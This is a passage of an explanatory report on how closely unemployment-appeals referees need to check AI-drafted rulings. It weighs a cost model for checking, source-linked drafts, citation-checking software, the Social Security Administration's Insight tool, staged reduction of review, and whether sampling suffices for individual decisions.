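A referee can review as carefully as before if the tool saves time only on composing, formatting and legal research. Reviewing less does no harm if the drafts are so accurate that the skipped checks would have found nothing, or if they prevent as many errors as they add. It leads to more errors if the drafts contain faults that the skipped checks would have caught.

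The number of closed cases and the working time are the same in all three situations. Official statistics would not distinguish them either. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Time Lapse & Average Age of Appeals* describes the figures that states report each month. These figures cover time lapse, case aging, how states dispose of appeals, and how often rulings reverse earlier decisions, but none measures how closely a referee read the evidence.

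To tell the three outcomes apart, an office would have to check a sample of its issued rulings for errors. The sample would have to include rulings that nobody appealed, because reversals by a higher board would not reveal errors in those.

### When reviewing less could be justified

Slow rulings also do harm. In an ABC15 report on Arizona's backlog of unemployment appeals, a 56-year-old claimant had run out of money and borrowed as much as possible from family. If shorter reviews would get many such people paid weeks earlier, a small increase in errors might be worth accepting. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that people have to accept some risk from both humans and AI, but that agencies must first establish that a tool is at least as good as a human.

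Lijo offers a way to calculate when checking stops being worthwhile. In this model, a reviewer searches for an error that may or may not be in the draft. A longer search is more likely to find it, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Checking pays only if the share of faulty drafts is above a threshold:

> Threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

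In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent. Nevada's contract allows the wrong decision in 10 percent of drafts, about 12 times the threshold. On these assumptions, Nevada's referees should keep checking even if the tool performs somewhat better than the contract requires.

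Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

> Average time to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. With 10 percent of drafts faulty, the formula gives a checking time of about 12 minutes per draft, and about 0.85 percent of rulings go out with an error. A referee who wrongly believed that only 1 percent of drafts were faulty would check each for less than a minute, and about 8.5 percent of rulings would go out with an error. That referee would appear to save 12 minutes per ruling, but each ruling would take 33.5 minutes more once the extra errors are counted.

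Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

An agency therefore needs good evidence of accuracy before it reduces review. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, it would have to check 352 drafts fully and find no errors. Nevada has publicly reported only dozens of tests, and even 50 tests without an error would be consistent with an error rate of almost 6 percent. The agency would also need separate evidence for each kind of case, because a tool that handles attendance disputes well may handle medical ones poorly.

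An agency that counts only its own staff's time can also use the model to justify too little checking. If an error takes 30 minutes to find, as an omission in a long hearing easily could, the threshold rises to about 5 percent, and the agency would leave more errors in its rulings because they were hard to find. Counting claimants' losses from missed errors as well would lower the threshold again.

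Those losses can be large compared with the time saved. Suppose shorter reviews save 18 minutes per ruling but let through three more errors per 100 rulings, each of which costs a claimant $4,000 in benefits. Over 100 rulings, the agency saves 30 hours and claimants lose $12,000, or $400 for every hour saved.

Less review is easier to defend when the record is short, nobody disputes the facts, and the losing party could easily notice a mistake and have it corrected. An appeal filed a month late with no explanation might qualify. The cook's appeal would not, because it depends on which witness the referee believes, and the most important evidence is a remark that the draft left out.

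## Can checking be made quicker without being less thorough?

Some parts of checking can be made quicker without being less thorough. Checking software and links to the hearing record can help an adjudicator trace what a draft states more quickly, but they do little to help find what it leaves out. An adjudicator can avoid much of the search for omissions by making the findings first and using AI only to write them up. Checking just a sample of drafts would save the most time, but it is hard to reconcile with giving every claimant an individual decision.

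### Links from each finding to the record

In a source-linked draft, each factual statement points to the page or recording time that supports it. In the hotel cook's case, a finding about the warning might read:

> On March 12, the supervisor told the claimant that "if she missed one more shift without calling, she was done." (Recording, 14:32 to 14:50; Exhibit 3, warning form)

The referee clicks the timestamp, listens to 18 seconds of testimony and opens the form to confirm the date, all in about a minute. Without the links, the referee would have to search the transcript for words such as "March" or "warned" and read around each match. Following such links would also have exposed two of the errors in the earlier draft, the wrong date and the softened word "reminded".

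The earlier draft also left out the supervisor's admission that he arrived at seven. Links would not have helped with that, because the draft had no sentence about his arrival to link to the recording. Links are also little use for checking statements that something is missing. If a draft says the cook offered no evidence of her call, no single moment in the recording can confirm it, so the referee has to know the rest of the record.

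How much time links save depends on whether the referee also rereads the whole transcript. Suppose a ruling has 40 factual statements, and confirming each one takes two minutes without a link and half a minute with one. Links would cut that work from 80 minutes to 20. But a referee who rereads the transcript of a one-hour hearing, which takes about 38 minutes, will come across most of the linked passages anyway. Links therefore save the most time for a referee who remembers the hearing well enough to skip the reread.

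An office could also have software use the links to shade every part of the transcript that a finding cites, so that the referee reads only the rest. If the findings cite 15 minutes of a one-hour hearing, the other 45 minutes take about 28 minutes to read. That saves only 10 minutes, but it directs the referee to the testimony that the draft doesn't cite.

The most relevant timings come from the Los Angeles trial, where a tool that quoted its evidence saved law students the most time on facts they would otherwise have had to search for. But the tool also recommended an answer, so the quotations may not account for all the time saved. In the Home Office pilot, some officials said they saved little time because source references were missing.

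The links also have to work. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems answer 185 legal questions from supplied passages and cite a passage for each claim. With no further help, the underlying model reached the right conclusion in 57.3 percent of its answers, but only 38.4 percent were right and also had citations that all led to a supplied passage. A reader checking the other correct answers would have found a missing or broken link.

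### Software that checks claims and citations

A working link can still lead to a passage that does not support the claim. Qian and colleagues' system, also called GANDR, therefore uses one AI program to write an answer and another to check it. The checker receives the question, the source passages and the finished answer, but not the first program's reasoning, which might bias it. It splits the answer into single claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. In one example, the answer included the claim that a contract did not address who owned intellectual property, citing a clause about sharing revenue. The link worked, but the checker marked the claim as unsupported.

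Two people with legal training judged 148 claims so that the researchers could test the checker. Of the claims it flagged as weak, 80 percent were weak according to the annotators (its precision). Of all the weak claims, it flagged 88 percent (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is 0.84 out of 1. One flag in five was a false alarm, and about one weak claim in eight got no flag. The checker was much less reliable at choosing among its four labels, so a referee should treat any flag only as a reason to check the claim.

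GANDR also had the highest share of correct answers with working citations, 70.8 percent. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the instructions given to the writing program and a simple test of the answer's format, not to the claim checker. When they let the checker hold back any answer that scored below 95 percent, the system rewrote almost everything and the share fell to 48.1 percent. This suggests that an appeals office should send the checker's flags to the referee rather than let the software rewrite the draft by itself.

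Software can also check whether legal citations are real and accurate. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, researchers at Princeton University assembled 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022. They planted errors in half of the excerpts, such as invented cases, wrong page numbers and altered quotations, and asked AI systems to find them. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code tool, had the highest F1 score, 68.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.0 percent but caught more of the errors.

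| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76.1% | 40.8% |
| Recall | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| F1 score | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Errors caught out of 100 | 63 | 84 |
| Flags raised in the process | 83 | 207 |
| False alarms among those flags | 20 | 123 |

The system with the lower F1 score may be better for an appeals office. If a referee needs three minutes to follow up each flag, following up GPT-5's 124 additional flags would take about six hours and reveal 21 more errors, or one for every 18 minutes of work. That would be worthwhile if each missed error later caused three hours of rework, as in the cook's example.

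False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in real rulings than in this test, because about a quarter of the test's citations contained an error. If only 2 percent of the citations in an office's drafts were wrong and Opus 4.8 flagged correct ones as often as it did in the test, about five out of six flags would be false alarms. A referee who keeps following up flags and finding no error might start to ignore them.

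An appeals office would have some advantages over these systems, which often lacked the documents they needed. Free databases omit some cases and page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 52.8 percent of wrong page references, compared with 95.2 percent of misquotations. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct citations that were missing from the main free database, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds. Nevada's referees have the complete hearing record and can look up state laws by number. Both top-scoring models are also older than the best now available, so a current checker would probably do better.

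Even a perfect checker could confirm that a form dated March 12 mentions a warning, but the referee would still have to decide whether an unsigned form is good enough evidence, whether the warning had expired and whom to believe. A checker that starts from the draft's claims would also miss the supervisor's admission if the draft omitted it.

### Having AI write less

An office can also reduce checking by giving the tool less to write. Williams lists this as an option for lawyers who find verification burdensome. They can divide the task and use AI only for parts that they can verify and that the tool is known to do well.

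The most cautious approach is to have AI draft only the procedural history and the standard statement of the law. In the cook's case, those parts would cover the date of the denial, the date of her appeal, the 11-day limit, who attended the hearing and Nevada's definition of misconduct. The referee can check the dates against the case file and the definition against an approved text in a few minutes, without going back to the testimony.

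AI also saves little time here, because a good template already supplies most of this text and software can fill in the rest without generative AI. The Social Security Administration (SSA), for example, has a tool that fills in a form with case details and calculates the appeal deadline, allowing for weekends and holidays. If a ruling takes an hour to write, and these passages account for 10 minutes of that and take two minutes to check, AI saves at most eight minutes, and less where a template already exists.

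In a more ambitious version, the referee decides the case, lists the findings and reasons, and has AI turn the list into a ruling. The cook's referee might write:

- Missed the June 14 shift. Call list shows a call to the hotel at 6 a.m.
- Spoken warning on March 12, expired after 90 days under the hotel's policy.
- Supervisor arrived at 7, so he could not know whether she called. I believe her.
- No misconduct. Reverse the denial.

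The referee then compares the draft with this short list instead of with an hour of testimony. If the draft includes a fact that is not on the list, such as a signature on the warning form, the referee should remove or verify it. Checking software could help with this comparison because the list is short and complete.

Suppose the list takes 15 minutes to write, comparing the draft with it takes 10 and corrections take five. The total is 30 minutes, half the hour an unaided ruling takes. A full AI draft for the same case would take 48 to 68 minutes with a full reread. The list method is quicker because the referee makes the findings as usual, from memory, notes and whatever rereading they would do without AI. The ruling can therefore be as thorough as an unaided one, but no more so. If the referee forgot the supervisor's admission, the ruling would omit it too.

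This division of labor is older than AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe how SSA's judges have long written instructions for a decision, which a staff writer turns into a draft for the judge to review. Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, likewise has AI draft a ruling only after he has decided on the judgment. According to Williams, New York's advisory committee on AI in the courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. The state's interim policy, however, treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing.

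This approach does not find unfamiliar law or remind the referee of an overlooked issue, as a full draft can. Two of Colorado's adjudicators valued that help. The approach may also remove a useful test of the reasoning, since people sometimes discover that an argument doesn't work only when they try to write it out in full.

### AI that checks what people write

For years, SSA has also used the reverse arrangement, in which software checks what people write. Its Insight program reads decisions on disability benefits and flags possible mistakes. Glaze and colleagues report that it checks for roughly 30 quality issues. For example, it can compare a claimant's date of birth with an age-related rule that the decision cites. Staff in hearing offices run it on drafts before the judge issues the decision, and staff at the appeals level run it on decisions that judges have already issued.

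With Insight, a person still makes the findings and writes the draft, so the adjudicator has no machine-written text to trace. Insight shortens the search for contradictions and missed legal steps. Similar software could warn the cook's referee that the findings point to a reversal but the order affirms the denial. It could also flag that 94 days passed between the warning and the missed shift, if the office recorded both dates and the 90-day limit as data.

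The best figures on Insight's effects come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level, where analysts review judges' decisions and recommend what to do with them. Analysts who used Insight recorded slightly more errors per case than those who did not (0.9 compared with 0.7), and their superiors returned fewer of their cases for more work (12.6 percent compared with 21.5 percent). Cases handled with Insight also took 4.7 fewer days.

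Those days are turnaround time, so they do not show how many minutes analysts saved. Using Insight was also voluntary, and more careful or faster analysts may have been more willing to try it. If Insight caused the whole difference in returned cases, it prevented about nine returns per 100 cases. At an hour of rework each, that would save about five minutes per case, so Insight would save time overall only if analysts spent less than five minutes per case on its flags.

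The inspectors also surveyed staff about the effect on their processing time. Staff in hearing offices, where people write the decisions, gave much less favorable answers.

| Reported effect of Insight | Appeals staff | Hearing office staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
| Slower | 15 | 16 |
| Other answers | 48 | 15 |

One user gave the plausible reason that Insight provided most of its feedback after the draft was complete, so acting on a flag meant rewriting part of the decision. Hearing office staff could have lost time this way and still improved their decisions, and 48 of the 70 did find the flags useful. But SSA had not tracked enough information for the inspectors to determine whether Insight improved the drafts or reduced the number of cases sent back on appeal.

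Fewer than half of the employees who received the survey answered it, and the software has probably changed since 2019. In an inventory of its AI systems, SSA (2024) says Insight gives adjudicators real-time alerts so they can fix problems before a case moves on. Earlier alerts might reduce the rewriting that the user complained about.

Insight was still in use at both levels in 2025, according to the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits' *Phase One Report* (2025). SSA also told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions in the future. If it does, Insight could check the AI's drafts, but someone would still need to compare them with the evidence. Insight analyzes the text of the decision and data about the case, so it could miss the omission of important testimony from a draft that is consistent and cites the right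 rules.

Other agencies may also find Insight hard to copy. SSA's disability decisions follow five legal steps in a fixed order, and staff write them in templates that reflect those steps. Glaze and colleagues consider this structure essential to the software's success. Nevada would need similarly uniform rulings, though current language models can probably handle more variation than Insight's older technology.

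### Checking less after a tool has passed tests

The remaining approach is to match the amount of checking to the tool's past performance. Williams contrasts two sets of rules for lawyers. New York's courts adopted a model rule in March 2026 that individual judges can choose to apply. It requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains nothing fabricated. The American Bar Association's guidance allows less checking after successful tests.

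Neither rule governs referees in Nevada, but an appeals office faces the same choice. Full review protects people even when nobody knows how often the tool fails. But it takes as long with an excellent tool as with a poor one, and requiring it does not ensure that people do it. Williams describes a law firm with a written policy of verifying AI output, where a lawyer still filed documents containing invented material.

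Adjusting checks to a tool's test results could save much more time, but the tests have to match the work. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has used a tool successfully on short documents and then gives it a larger set of long ones. Similarly, a drafting tool that does well on 20-minute hearings might miss more in a five-hour hearing. Models also change, sometimes without a new version name, so an office would have to repeat its tests.

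The office must also be careful not to treat a high acceptance rate as success in itself. If referees accept 95 percent of drafts without changes, the tool may be very accurate or the referees may be reading too quickly. Only a full check of some accepted drafts would show which.

### Reducing review in stages

An office without test results could gather them by starting with full review and relaxing it as the tool proves reliable. The scheme below is an invented example with three stages. The last column shows the highest plausible true error rate if referees had fully checked every draft up to that point and found no errors.

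| Drafts | Referee's review | Plausible error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Fully checks each draft before issuing the ruling | Up to 3% |
| 101st to 500th | Fully checks each ruling after issuing it | Up to 0.6% |
| After that | Fully checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The first two stages would take a lot of time. Showing that the error rate is below 0.85 percent takes 352 full checks without an error. At 58 minutes each, that is about 340 hours, or nearly 10 weeks for one referee who works 35 hours a week. A separate test for each kind of case would multiply those hours. A large state might recover the time quickly, but an office with a few hundred appeals a year might never do so.

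The weekly sample would then have to reveal any new problems. If an office fully checked 20 rulings a week, the first week's sample would have an 88 percent chance of including a fault that affected one ruling in 10, but only an 18 percent chance of including one that affected one in 100. Sampling therefore reveals common faults quickly, such as a tool that has started citing an outdated law, but it can take months to reveal a rare one.

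### Is a sample enough for an individual decision?

Even a very low error rate would leave a legal and moral problem. A sample can show that 99 percent of rulings are sound, but not whether a particular claimant's ruling is one of them. Williams compares AI drafting with software that searches for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Courts accept that software partly because the legal standard is itself a rate, the share of relevant documents found. A ruling has to be right for the people in the case, so a good average does not excuse a false finding about the cook.

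Supporters of sampling could reply that agencies already use it, but at SSA the sample is an additional check on cases that someone has already decided individually. Since fiscal year 2011, SSA has reviewed randomly selected decisions in claimants' favor before paying them. In 2014 and 2015 this covered 1.6 percent of such decisions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. If a referee signed AI drafts unread and a colleague checked one in 50, the other 49 claimants would have no human decision.

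Whether sampling is reasonable therefore depends largely on what the office samples. A referee who has heard the witnesses, decided the disputed facts and chosen the outcome has given the cook an individual decision. The office could then reasonably check only a sample of the procedural dates and standard legal passages that AI added, provided it had tested the tool on them. But the referee should check the findings on the warning and the phone call in every case, because they determine whether the cook gets her benefits.

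Appeals with no disputed facts are harder to classify. If a claimant filed a month late and gave no reason, a referee might need only two minutes to confirm the dates and look for an explanation in the file. Sampling would save those two minutes, or about 33 hours for every 1,000 such appeals. That is a small gain for giving up the only human review before a claimant loses the right to a benefits hearing.
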